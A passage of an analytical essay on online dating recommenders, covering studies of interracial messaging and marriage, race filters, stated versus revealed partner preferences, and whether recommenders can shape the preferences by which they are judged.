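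Users who replied to a message from someone of another race then sent "over twice as many new interracial messages" as they otherwise would have, Lewis said in a USA Today report carried by The Durango Herald. These messages went to other people of the same race as the original sender, according to KPBS's *How To Make Online Dating Less Segregated, In One Easy Step*. The change was largest in the groups that otherwise kept most to themselves, and among users whom someone of another race had contacted for the first time. After about a week, users went back to their old habits. The doubling started from a low level, and interracial messages remained rare.

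### Expected rejection or changed taste

Lewis calls his explanation "pre-emptive discrimination". After a lifetime of experience with racism, people expect those of other races to turn them down, so they don't write to them. A message from someone of another race contradicts that expectation. In the rule for saying yes, it raises *p*, the attainability belief, for the sender's race and leaves taste unchanged. "It's not that people's levels of prejudice are changing," Lewis told USA Today. But in *Online dating study shows racial prejudices can be easily altered* (2013), he says that our behaviour can "impact the prejudices of others", which seems to contradict this. The study wasn't designed to find the reason, according to the same article.

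The gap between first messages and replies supports his explanation. For a user deciding whether to reply, *p* is already close to 1. If taste alone produced the racial pattern, the pattern should be about as strong in replies as in first messages. The comparison isn't perfect, because senders may pick people whose profiles suggest they are open to interracial dating, and because replying is easier than writing first.

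It is harder to say why users sent more interracial messages afterwards. A pleasant exchange could make someone like a group more, and this effect too would probably be strongest the first time. Lewis thinks the change faded because few of the new messages got a reply, which ended users' new optimism. But discouraged users would have stopped writing even if their tastes had changed, so the fading doesn't show whether tastes changed either.

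Replies could provide a better test. If a user's taste had changed, they should still be more likely to answer people of that race several weeks later, even after they had stopped messaging them first. Records of each message's sender, recipient and time would be enough to check this.

Self-selection is a further problem, because recipients choose whether to answer a message. Someone who had already decided to look more widely that week would be more likely both to answer and to write to others. And if learning of a stranger's interest were the whole explanation, the message should have raised the recipient's hopes whether or not they answered. A fairer test would compare everyone who received such a message with similar users who didn't, since other people decide who receives one.

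A change in which profiles users were shown is a less likely explanation here than on an app that shows each user a short ranked list, because OkCupid users could find anyone's profile and set their own filters (Ars Technica, *Dating still segregated, but people cross racial lines once contacted*, 2013).

Expected rejection is probably at least part of the explanation. Lewis's data are consistent with Yoo and colleagues' randomised experiment, in which seeing likes led to more interracial matches, but they couldn't have established the role of expected rejection on their own.

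These brief changes also show no sign of accumulating. Mic's *OKCupid Data Reveals the Disturbing Truth About How People Pick Their Partners* quotes OkCupid's Christian Rudder saying that users were "certainly no more open-minded than they used to be" and that racial bias had, if anything, "intensified a bit". However, the site's membership changed over those years, so its averages don't show how individual users changed.

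Years of contact may have more lasting effects. *More than just friends* (2024) links the racial diversity of people's school cohorts to their interracial relationships as adults. The link was no stronger for relationships that began at school, at a younger age or near the school, so introductions through school friends probably don't explain it. The study concludes that diversity changed "attitudes or beliefs", which could mean whom people were attracted to or how they expected others to respond to them.

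### Eleven platforms and a decade of marriages

*The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026) examines whether dating platforms have changed who marries whom in the United States. It uses data from the American Community Survey, a government survey, on 766,074 heads of household who married between 2008 and 2018. Of these, 87.7% had a spouse of the same race.

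The government survey doesn't record how couples met, so Hwang and colleagues estimated how often people in each state searched Google for each of eleven platforms each year, relative to the state's population. They treat this as a measure of local attention to a platform, which should roughly match how much people there use it.

They then tested whether same-race marriage fell more where a platform's popularity rose more. Their method, a two-way fixed-effects regression, removes permanent differences between states and changes that affected every state in the same year. They also allowed each state, race and education level to follow its own steady trend, and adjusted for local demographics and racial attitudes.

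The table shows how the share of same-race marriages changed with a one-standard-deviation rise in local popularity, for seven of the platforms.

| Platform | Race filter | Change in same-race marriages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | None | −0.9 |
| eHarmony | Paid version only | −0.4 |
| Match.com | Paid version only | +0.5 |
| Zoosk | Yes | +0.5 |
| OkCupid | Yes | 0.0 |
| Hinge | Yes | 0.0 |
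| MeetMe | None | 0.0 |

The results for eHarmony, Match.com and Zoosk are significant at the 5% level. Tinder's is significant only at the 10% level when the regression includes all eleven platforms, but at the 5% level when it includes Tinder alone. Popularity had little relation to whether spouses had the same level of education. Coffee Meets Bagel was the exception, with 0.4 points fewer same-education marriages.

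Same-race marriage fell by 3 points between 2008 and 2018, so Hwang and colleagues say that the Tinder effect accounts for nearly 30% of the decline. This compares the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in Tinder's popularity with the whole decline. It doesn't measure how much of the decline Tinder caused, which depends on how far Tinder's popularity rose. If its popularity had jumped in 2013 from zero to the same steady level in every state, the rise would equal about two standard deviations. By the same arithmetic, Tinder would then account for about 60% of the decline, which seems high for one app.

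### Whether Tinder was the cause

Reading these figures as effects of Tinder requires two assumptions. One is parallel trends, meaning that without Tinder, same-race marriage would have changed by the same amount, after the adjustments, in states where the app became popular as in states where it didn't. This would fail if, for example, Massachusetts began attracting people who used Tinder and were unusually open to marrying someone of another race.

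The other assumption, strong parallel trends, is that all states would respond the same way to the same level of Tinder's popularity. It would fail if Tinder caught on mainly in places where people were readiest to use it to date across racial lines. The estimate would then exaggerate what Tinder would do elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge they can't test this assumption directly, and they adjust for racial attitudes partly to make it more believable.

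They can partly check the first assumption by looking at the years before Tinder's full launch in 2013. In those years, the trend in the quarter of states where Tinder later became most popular did not differ significantly from the trend in the other states, which is reassuring.

The results after the launch are less convincing. The yearly differences between the two groups of states were jointly significant (*p* = 0.02), but only the drop one year after the launch was significant individually. Hwang and colleagues also report a one-sided test with a *p*-value of 0.84, which shows only that the average difference wasn't clearly positive. Testing instead whether same-race marriage fell on average would give a *p*-value of about 0.16. When they compared the top half of states with the bottom half, the average difference was close to zero. Sorting states into two groups discards much of the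 variation in popularity, though, so this is a weaker test than the main regression.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain through couples who met on Tinder. In a separate survey by Hwang and colleagues, about a quarter of serious relationships had begun on dating platforms and a fifth of those on Tinder, or about 5% of the total. If a one-standard-deviation rise in popularity added that many Tinder couples to a year's marriages, those people would have to be 18 percentage points less likely to marry someone of their own race than if they had met their spouse some other way for same-race marriage to fall by 0.9 points. Tinder's share was probably higher among young couples in the later years, which would reduce the required difference, but the estimate still looks rather large.

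Other details suggest that the effect is real. The association was stronger among people born after 1980 and people with internet access at home, who were more likely to use Tinder. It was also about the same size when the researchers used only data from the years around the launch. Tinder probably increased interracial marriage somewhat, but the evidence doesn't establish by how much.

### Who uses a race filter

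Race filters can affect these outcomes by removing people before the user sees them, but Hwang and colleagues accept that filters explain only part of the pattern. Tinder, which has no race filter, and Match.com and Zoosk, which do, fit this explanation. However, eHarmony has a filter and was associated with fewer same-race marriages, while MeetMe has none and was associated with no difference. Hwang and colleagues checked the filters in 2022, four years after their marriage data end, so some platforms may have had different filters when the couples met.

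Their survey, from early 2022, gives more direct evidence. It covered 1,986 White and Black Americans aged about 31 to 51, of whom 57% had dated online. Among the online daters, 23% had used a race filter. Those with a stronger preference for a partner of their own race were more likely to have used one, but the link was modest, with a preference one standard deviation stronger associated with an increase of 4 percentage points.

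The researchers then took 402 people who had been in at least two serious relationships and compared each person's relationships with one another. This removes any fixed difference between people who date online and people who don't. In densely populated states, people were about 9 percentage points less likely to have a partner of their own race when they had met that partner online, although this was significant only at the 10% level. The difference disappeared for people whose preference for their own race was one standard deviation above average.

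In sparsely populated states, meeting online made no clear difference overall to the chance of having a same-race partner. But among people who had used a race filter, it raised that chance by about 33 percentage points more than among those who hadn't. People with a strong preference for their own race accounted for most of this increase. Those who had the preference but didn't use the filter were no more likely to meet a same-race partner online. A plausible explanation is that people with this preference have trouble finding the partners they want nearby, and the filter helps them do so.

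On this account, the filter helps people act on a preference they already have, so it changes the menu without inducing a preference shift. But the effect in sparsely populated states rests on very few cases. If those states matched the survey's averages, only about two dozen of their 425 relationships would have begun online and involved someone who used the filter. Hwang and colleagues also didn't ask whether people had used the filter to find that partner, or which races they had selected.

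The timing of the questions is a more serious problem for studying how preferences form, because people stated their preferences in 2022, after their relationships had begun. Someone who had used a filter, met a partner of their own race and been happy might have come to prefer their own race as a result. The survey would record the same strong preference and filter use for that person as for someone who had held the preference all along. Also, one of the statements, that same-race couples are more likely to stay together, measures a belief about relationships more than a taste.

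### Smaller age gaps

The findings for age differ from those for race. *Dating apps tend to encourage age similarity rather than diversity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Jisu Park of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. Park used a 2017 survey in which 3,292 American adults, 298 of them in same-sex relationships, reported how they had met their current or most recent partner.

People who met their partner online had 37.4% lower odds of an age gap of six years or more. About 25% of people in different-sex relationships reported such a gap, and lowering the odds by that much would reduce the share to about 17%. Large gaps were more common among same-sex couples (41%), even though they were three times as likely to have met online. Without online dating, their age gaps might therefore have been even larger.

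Meeting online was associated with interracial relationships among same-sex couples but not among different-sex couples. The result for different-sex couples could be consistent with the marriage records. If Tinder increases interracial marriage and Match.com reduces it, a survey that counts both as "online" could show no difference.

Filters may help explain why online couples are closer in age. In the survey by Hwang and colleagues, 59% of online daters had filtered by age, more than by anything else. Fear of rejection may also contribute, since the users in Yoo and colleagues' experiment who could see likes had matches with larger age gaps. Either way, people could end up with partners closer to their own age without coming to prefer them more. Park's data can't separate the effects of the platforms' design from those of users' preferences, and people who date online may have had different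 preferences about age from the start.

### What couples reveal about wants

People's preferences can produce similar couples without search frictions or a platform to bring them together. In *Matching and sorting in online dating*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) estimated the preferences of a dating site's users from their profiles and contacts, then used Gale and Shapley's algorithm to pair them without search frictions. The predicted couples resembled the matches people made on the site. Using the same preferences to predict marriages produced homogamy much like that in real marriages, but the predictions fell short of some of the similarity between real spouses. The researchers suggest that frictions may explain the difference.

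This conclusion depends on whether contacts reveal preferences or partly reflect a fear of rejection. In *What makes you click?* (2010), the same researchers tested whether users strategically departed from their true preferences and found no evidence of it. That result is hard to reconcile with Lewis's explanation. The disagreement may come from differences between the sites, because the chance of a reply matters less where writing takes little effort and risks little embarrassment. Yoo and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence on this point because it was randomised. Hitsch and colleagues may therefore have attributed too much to taste.

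Even when preferences alone lead similar people to marry, those people may not want someone similar. In a group of two men and two women, one man and one woman might be graduates, and all four might prefer to marry a graduate. The graduates would then choose each other, leaving the other two to pair up. Both couples would match on education, although the two non-graduates wanted to marry graduates.

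Patterns that look like preferences can also arise by chance. *Who is Dating Whom* (Xia, Tu and colleagues, 2014) studied 200,000 users of the Chinese dating site Baihe. Men seemed to seek women shorter than themselves, and women seemed to seek taller men. But messages sent to people picked at random would have followed almost the same pattern, presumably because men are taller on average. An operator that took these messages as evidence of a height preference could hide tall women from men who would have been happy to meet them.

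Marriage records need a similar comparison. In Hwang and colleagues' data, 87.7% of people had a spouse of their own race. If they had married at random within a population with the same racial make-up, about 56% would have. The gap of about 32 points is far too large to be due to chance, but it combines the effects of taste, expected rejection, and people of different races often living in different places.

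Platforms also differ in who joins and how they search, which complicates comparisons between them. Suppose Nora, the invented user from earlier, joined a site that let her filter by race, and did so. The site would have no record of how she responded to anyone the filter excluded. On Tinder she would see some of those people and might like a few. The two operators could then infer different racial preferences for her in the same month. If she married someone she had met on Tinder, the marriage would show that she was willing to choose that person from the options she had, but not whether Tinder had changed her taste or how she would have ranked the people she never saw.

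Records would be more informative if they followed the same users through a change in the options a platform gives them. When a platform removes a race filter, for instance, researchers could compare how former filter users respond to messages from people of other races in the first week and six months later. A lasting rise in replies would be better evidence of a change in taste than a rise in interracial couples. Researchers would still need to compare these users with similar users on a platform that kept its filter, to account for changes that would have happened anyway.

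## What people say they want, whom they are drawn to, and how stable both are

Comparing someone's taste before and after they use a dating app makes most sense if their taste was already fairly settled. Many matching services assume settled tastes when they ask new users what they want in a partner and choose candidates partly from the answers. If these stated preferences don't predict attraction, they are a poor guide for a recommender and a poor baseline for measuring how it has changed users' tastes.

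### Predicting who will like whom

Psychologists call the traits people say they want in a partner their ideals. In most speed-dating studies, including Eastwick and Finkel's well-known 2008 study, participants state their ideals on a form and meet potential partners several days later. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2008 study among the studies of first meetings in which stated ideals did little to predict attraction. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel) sums up this research with an example. If Laura says she prefers extraverted men and Ben says he is extraverted, that does not make her more likely to be attracted to him.

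Joel and colleagues then tried to predict attraction from much more information. They recruited two samples of students, one of 163 and one of 187. The students spent half an hour answering questions about personality, values, well-being, their own traits and their ideals. A week or two later, they each had four-minute dates with about 12 people and rated how much they desired each person.

The researchers divided every rating into parts. Suppose ratings average 5 overall, Nora's average 4 because she is choosy, and the women who meet Sam give him 7 on average. We would expect Nora to give Sam 5 − 1 + 2 = 6. If she gives him 8, the extra 2 points are specific to this pair. Pair-specific desire accounted for 31% to 36% of the variation in ratings, more than either the dates' general popularity or the raters' general choosiness. People also pay matching services to predict this pair-specific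 desire, since recommending popular people is easy.

Joel and colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, to predict desire. The method can find combinations of traits that researchers didn't specify in advance, such as a liking for extraverts among people with low self-esteem. It explained 5% to 18% of the variation in how much students desired their dates in general, and 18% to 27% of the variation in how much their dates desired them. For pair-specific desire, the figure ranged from −4.6% to 1.3%. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every pair.

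The method doesn't seem to be at fault, because it detected the effects of combinations of traits and preferences in artificial data that contained them. But the participants were all undergraduates, so the study couldn't show whether people match on age or social background. Joel and colleagues also acknowledge that pair-specific desire might depend on many tiny effects, which only a study of thousands of people could detect.

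The result is evidence against matching dating app users by questionnaire. It is weaker evidence against prediction in general, because an app also has photographs and a record of each user's past choices, and these may reflect tastes that users can't describe.

### Four ways to measure a match

The worldwide test was far larger, with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner and how well each trait described a real person. Those in a relationship rated their partner, and single people rated the person they would most like to be with. All participants also reported their romantic feelings for the person they rated.

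Earlier researchers had used four different tests of whether ideals matter, but few had reported more than one. Eastwick and colleagues ran all four on the same data.

| Measure | What it tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal–trait correlation | Do people who want a trait more also rate their partner higher on it? | 0.33 on average |
| Raw pattern | Do people feel more for someone whose profile across all 35 traits resembles their ideals? | 0.37 |
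| Corrected pattern | The same, after subtracting the sample's average from every rating | 0.19 |
| Single trait | Does a trait raise romantic feelings more among people who say they want it more? | 0.04 on average |

The effects are in standard deviations, so people whose raw pattern was one standard deviation higher had romantic feelings 0.37 standard deviations stronger.

The raw pattern looks strong mainly because people want similar things. Participants rated loyalty 10.1 out of 11 on average, and being disorganised or careless 2.8. Anyone who thinks highly of their partner will probably describe them as loyal and organised, which matches that person's ideals and nearly everyone else's. A match with the average participant's ideals predicted romantic feelings (0.37) just as well as a match with the person's own ideals. When both kinds of match were in the same analysis, the average ideals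 had an effect of 0.34 and the person's own distinctive ideals only 0.11, so people's ideals predict their feelings mostly through what almost everyone wants.

This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Researchers who studied couples often used the raw pattern and found clear effects, while those who studied first meetings tended to test one trait at a time and found almost none. An 80% chance of detecting a single-trait effect of 0.04 requires about 4,475 people, far more than any earlier study had. When Eastwick and colleagues applied the same measure to both groups, the corrected pattern had almost the same effect for people in relationships (0.17) as for single people (0.19).

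They estimate that distinctive ideals explain 2% to 4% of what makes particular pairs compatible. This is close to the roughly zero that Joel and colleagues found, and a study of 350 students could easily have missed an effect that small.

An app would still learn something from asking users about religion. The single-trait effect was 0.13 for being religious, on which people differ a lot, but close to zero for warmth and attractiveness, which nearly everyone wants. The app would therefore learn less from asking whether users would like someone kind.

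The delay between stating an ideal and judging a person may also matter a great deal. Eastwick and colleagues surveyed a separate group of 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Of these, 189 were single in the first survey and had a partner by the second. The ideals they stated in the first survey predicted their feelings for the new partner, with a corrected-pattern effect of 0.24. For the 687 who were single both times and rated the person they most wanted, the effect was 0.01.

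Users of a dating app resemble the second group, since they state their ideals when they join and may still be single when they judge candidates months later. The single people in the worldwide sample answered everything in one sitting, which may have reminded them of their ideals. Eastwick and colleagues don't know the reason for the result, but they also suggest that rejection may have changed the ideals of those who stayed single. If the result holds up, a sign-up questionnaire could be nearly useless a few months later.

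In the same data, being a good lover ranked 12th among stated preferences but had the strongest link with romantic feelings. Smelling good ranked 15th among stated preferences but 4th by the strength of that link, while being a good listener ranked 5th among stated preferences but 14th by that measure. Men rated looks as more important than women did, and women rated earning potential as more important than men did, but the links between these traits and romantic feelings were practically identical for both sexes.

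These revealed rankings warrant some caution because the same person supplied both ratings. Someone may well rate their partner's smell highly because they are in love, so the mismatch doesn't prove that people are wrong about what attracts them.

Participants also rated three other people they knew, which let the researchers estimate how much individuals differ in the weight they give each trait, the closest thing in the study to taste. Differences in the weight on a single trait explained about 3% of the variation in romantic feelings on average, and never more than 5%. So if an app changed how much someone cares about one trait, the effect on their choices could be hard to see.

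### Couples who met on Baihe

Stated preferences predicted partners among users of the Chinese dating site Baihe. *Potentials-Attract or Likes-Attract in Human Mate Choice in China* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studied 590 couples who had met on the site and compared the partner each person had described at registration with the one they found.

| Characteristic | Correlation for women | Correlation for men |
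|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Education | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Height | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.12 | 0.24 |

An earlier speed-dating study found no such link. He and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the speed daters had only five minutes together and chose without having to consider whether the other person liked them. Cultural differences may also have contributed.

These figures are ideal–trait correlations, though, and have many possible explanations. A woman's own age explained about 34% of the variation in her partner's age, while her stated preference explained about 17% (0.42 squared). People often end up with someone near their own age, perhaps because of whom they meet as well as what they asked for. The site could also have used stated preferences to decide whom to show, which would to some extent make partners match those preferences. The sample included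 only couples who had reported their success to the site.

The Baihe results can still be consistent with the speed-dating results. Users can see age, education and height on a profile and rule people out before any contact. Ideals may therefore affect whom users consider, even if they do little to predict attraction between two people who have met.

### The same people 13 years later

In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023) followed up participants in a 2006 speed-dating study in Berlin, all of whom had been single at the time. About 13 years later, 204 of the original 382, by then 46 on average, again rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner.

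The researchers grouped the characteristics into eight dimensions and correlated the two sets of ratings. The correlation would have been 1 if everyone had kept the same position relative to the others, but it averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.31 for warmth and trustworthiness to 0.47 for status and resources and for adventurousness and confidence. On average, then, the first ratings explained less than a fifth of the variation between people in the second.

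Some of that apparent change is noise in the questionnaire, since an earlier study found a correlation of only 0.85 after three weeks. Other studies found correlations of 0.65 after five months and 0.35 to 0.55 after two to three years. Most of the decline therefore seems to happen within the first few years, after which preferences seem fairly stable.

Each person's order of priorities was steadier. The correlation between a person's two profiles across the eight dimensions was 0.73, or 0.53 after the researchers adjusted for what people in general value.

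The averages changed little. On a five-point scale, status and resources rose from 2.74 to 2.88, and warmth and trustworthiness from 4.16 to 4.25, while vitality and attractiveness fell from 3.64 to 3.55. An operator that tracked only its users' average stated preferences could miss a lot of individual change.

Some of the change in preferences seems to be related to having children. Among the 107 people who had become parents since 2006 or intended to have a child, the average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.54 among the 63 who had no children and didn't intend to. The first group also came to care more about a partner's family orientation. Driebe and colleagues suggest that parenthood changes people's priorities, but people who come to care more about family may also be more likely to have children.

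Participants weren't very good at noticing how their ideals had changed. The researchers asked them about the changes after giving them a calendar of their homes, jobs and relationships to jog their memories. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the actual changes. They had some insight into changes in how much they valued family orientation (0.45), but almost none for status and resources (0.09), which they thought had become less important to them but had actually become more important.

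This gives a baseline for research on recommenders. If an app's users describe a different ideal partner after two years, much of that change could have happened without the app. A study that surveys people before and after they use an app would therefore need a comparison group, and asking users whether the app has changed them would be a poor substitute. The baseline is rough because some of the Berlin participants probably dated online between the surveys, most were highly educated, and only the second questionnaire specified a long-term partner.

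### Trusting the algorithm and testing it

Users' beliefs about the recommender can also affect both their dates and the data they generate. *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating* (Sharabi, 2021) surveyed online daters before and after a first date. Those with more faith in the matching process reported better dates. Sharabi concluded that whether the algorithm worked mattered less than whether people thought it did.

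This is a correlation, because nobody assigned people their beliefs. Cheerful people may both trust algorithms and enjoy dates. Others may have trusted the algorithm because it had already found them someone they liked writing to, so their belief would partly reflect a good match. Surveying people before the date makes it less likely that a good date produced the belief, but it doesn't rule out either explanation. OkCupid's experiment with false match scores is better evidence that such beliefs have an effect, although it followed only conversations.

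Some users are more suspicious. For *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating*, Ji (2026) interviewed 27 Chinese users born in the 1990s. Several said an app's suggestions became more alike the longer they used it. A software engineer from Sichuan noticed that after he liked someone, most of the next suggestions were of the same type. "Later, I deliberately started liking people from different types," he said, to see whether the suggestions would change. Another engineer clicked on people who weren't his usual type because the app had become too predictable.

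Ji recruited some participants through other participants, so the interviews can't show how common this is. The users may also be wrong about how the algorithms work, but they act on their beliefs, and those actions go into the data.

In the rule for saying yes, a strategic user has an extra reason to like someone. The condition becomes

p × u − c + s > v

where *s* is the value the user puts on the way this like will affect later suggestions. If *s* is large enough, the user will like a person they have no wish to meet. The operator's model has no term for *s*, so it attributes the like to attraction.

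A few such likes can greatly distort a user's record, because users give them to the kinds of people the app seldom shows. Suppose Nora would sincerely like 60% of climbers and 10% of other people. In one week, the app shows her 90 climbers and 10 others, so she likes 54 climbers and one other person. She then likes five more of the others to vary her suggestions. Her record now shows that she liked 54 of 90 climbers and 6 of 10 others, which is 60% of each group, so her preference for climbers no longer appears in the data.

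The next week, the app shows her many more non-climbers and she goes back to liking one in ten. A researcher looking for induced preference shifts could easily conclude that her taste had changed and then changed back. Data from more users wouldn't necessarily fix this, because people who are tired of one type will all tend to avoid it. Each like made as a test may also give someone false hope.

Charging users to control their recommendations probably encourages those who won't pay to try to steer the app with likes instead. One man told Ji that he was tempted to pay for membership because it would let him change his recommendation preferences. Other participants repeatedly changed their photos and tags to get more exposure, or waited hours before replying to feel in control. An operator that treats a slow reply as a lack of interest would misread the people who delayed on purpose.

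### Memory and revision

A more basic problem with asking people what they want is that their answers can change to fit what they have. Devenport, Davis-McCabe and Winter (2023), in *A Critical Review of the Literature*, note that people may adjust their ideals to match a partner, or their view of the partner to match their ideals, perhaps to protect the relationship. Changed ideals can't be the whole explanation, because the 189 Americans who found a partner between surveys had stated their ideals beforehand. But they rated their partners' traits themselves, so they may have seen what they hoped to see.

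Suppose Omar, whose app kept showing him Bs, is now happily married to one and says he always wanted someone like her. He may be right, or the app may have changed his taste before he met her, or he may have revised his ideals afterwards and forgotten the old ones. He could sincerely say the same thing in all three cases.

A record of his ideals from before he joined would show whether he had misremembered them, but not what had changed them. To separate the app's influence from changes after he met his wife, researchers would have to survey him again after months of suggestions but before he met her. They would also have to compare his answers with those of similar users who had seen other candidates.

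## The case for and against serving revealed preference

Most operators judge their recommendations by what users do, so revealed preference is the standard closest to what dating apps already use. Under this standard, if Nora, the invented user from earlier, picks one candidate when she could have picked another, the app should count the first as better for her and make such outcomes more likely.

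### From consistent choices to welfare

Revealed preference theory began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from observable choices rather than wants, because economists had no accepted way to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a good. He assumed that someone who chooses *x* when *y* is available never chooses *y* when *x* is available, a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference.

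*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how, in 1950, Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger condition that also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. A consumer who meets this condition behaves as if maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices.

These results are about consistency. To get from them to a rule for running a dating app, one must also claim that the ranking that fits a person's choices is the one they really hold, that satisfying this ranking makes their life better, and that the app should therefore aim to satisfy it. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the next. Samuelson was already concerned with welfare. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether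 a price change had left them better off.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to using one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual behaviour. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked in 1977, as quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to think it can't, because people's choices also reflect their concern for others and their commitments to traditions and ideals. A ranking that closely fits their choices therefore won't closely fit their own welfare. If a woman answers every message out of courtesy, for example, her replies reveal very little about whom she would like to meet.

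### Why choices deserve weight

The alternative, asking people what they want, works badly. In the 43-country study, people's distinctive ideals explained very little of what makes particular pairs compatible. People may also not know their type until they meet someone, which is the starting point of *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, by Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin. A man who discovers that he likes shy people may start writing to them well before he thinks to change his questionnaire.

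Choices that take time or effort are also harder to fake than answers. Anyone can claim to want a kind partner, but spending three evenings with one takes some commitment. A like takes very little effort and can easily mislead, since some users like unfamiliar types just to vary their suggestions.

Another objection to overriding users' choices is that it is paternalistic, because the operator has to substitute somebody else's idea of a good partner. IEA's *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* makes this charge against Sen, who distrusts choices made by people who have lowered their expectations to fit narrow options. It compares him with those who hold that a taste for fatty food doesn't reflect what people really want. The worry is serious in dating, since few people would want a company to tell them they are wrong about whom they find attractive.

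### Choices depend on beliefs

People choose according to what they believe about their options, but a log of choices doesn't record those beliefs, so two users with opposite tastes can leave identical logs. Beck illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam loves wasabi will predict Sam's next meal poorly. An operator makes the same mistake when it treats choices driven by fear of rejection as evidence of taste.

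Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, concludes that preferences are subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs. In his view, economists already use the word that way, even when they say a preference is nothing more than a choice.

A defender can reply that in economics a preference is just a pattern in choices, and that the pattern stays consistent if we describe the options finely enough. Thoma's example is a person who drinks coffee one day and tea before an important meeting the next. These choices are consistent if "tea before a meeting" is a separate option. Nora's choices can be made consistent in the same way. In March she preferred waiting to the climber, but in April, after a label marked the climber as likely to reply, she preferred the climber. This violates the weak axiom unless the climber with the label counts as a different option from the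 climber without it.

But if every new label creates a new option, the operator can't use Nora's likes from before the label to predict her likes after it. A recommender's purpose is to predict how users will respond to profiles they haven't seen, and as Beck points out, such predictions can depend on having the user's beliefs right.

It is better to measure people's beliefs about their chances. The North American platform that let a random group of users see who had liked them came close to doing this, and Chile's school system asked applicants directly. Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices wouldn't reveal preferences even if we knew the beliefs, because preferences and beliefs together don't determine a choice. This is probably right, but choices can still be useful evidence of preferences without being conclusive.

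So the objection defeats a naive reading of the log, but the standard survives in a modified form. An operator that corrects Nora's false beliefs before counting her choices serves what she would choose if she were informed. Many people would accept that change, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends the corresponding view of what makes a life go well.

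### Impulse and the length of a session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The model builds on the example of someone who eats a whole bowl of crisps at a party but may be hoping that the host won't refill it.

Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. On a dating app, the items would be profiles. After each one, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, a profile brings an average benefit *b* and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective side has had enough, further profiles bring no benefit and still cost *W*. The user nevertheless keeps going for as long as the impulsive side is hooked, which happens with probability *m* at each profile. Kleinberg and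 colleagues call this probability "moreishness". The averages are:

profiles per session = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit per session = (b − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The table shows the results when *b* is 3 and *W* is 1.

| Version of the app | q | m | Profiles per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's real interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
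| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Two of these changes double session length, but one also doubles the benefit to the user while the other halves it. An operator that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If the operator can adjust only moreishness, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user gets no benefit from the app. Engagement would climb steadily up to that point and then drop to zero, because the user's reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, would no longer open it.

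Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement is close to ideal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest longer while giving less value per item. A dating app could fail in the second way without addictive tricks, by making people look through fifty profiles to find what ten could have offered.

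The analysis also covers users who pick from several options at once. If each option has a one-in-ten chance of appealing to the user's impulsive side, the chance that at least one does is 47% on a screen of 6 options and 92% on a screen of 24. More options also give the reflective side a better selection, so the best number for the user can be higher or lower than the number that maximises engagement, though in the paper's examples it is usually lower.

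The objection assumes that people's reflective preferences represent what they really want. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this assumption openly, but the mathematics doesn't establish it. It is easy to accept for eating crisps or for the fortieth minute of swiping. It is harder to accept for attraction, because an unplanned liking for a stranger may be better evidence of what someone wants than a considered list of ideals. The model therefore provides a stronger argument against treating time spent as evidence of preference than against treating people's choice of partner that way.

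In the model, choices can be evidence of what a user wants. The decision to open the app matches what the user wants on reflection, so a supporter of revealed preference can say that the operator was counting the wrong choices.

### When a system helps to produce its own evidence

A more serious objection arises because the recommender affects the choices by which it is judged:

1. Revealed preference judges a recommender by its users' choices.
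2. The recommender's earlier suggestions affect those choices.
3. A recommender can therefore do well either by finding what users want or by leading them to choose what it offers.
4. So a good score doesn't show that it has served them.

OkCupid's false match scores led to more conversations, so they succeeded by the company's own measure. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance "by shaping what humans come to want".

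The problem would remain even if users were more rational. Suppose identical twins Ida and Ruth join different apps. Ida's app mostly suggests teachers, and Ruth's mostly suggests musicians. Neither twin ever gets a fact wrong or acts on impulse, and at every moment each ranks all the candidates consistently. Suppose also that people slowly grow fonder of the kind of person they keep seeing. After a year, Ida prefers teachers and Ruth prefers musicians. Each app now suggests its user's favourite kind of person every time and gets a perfect score.

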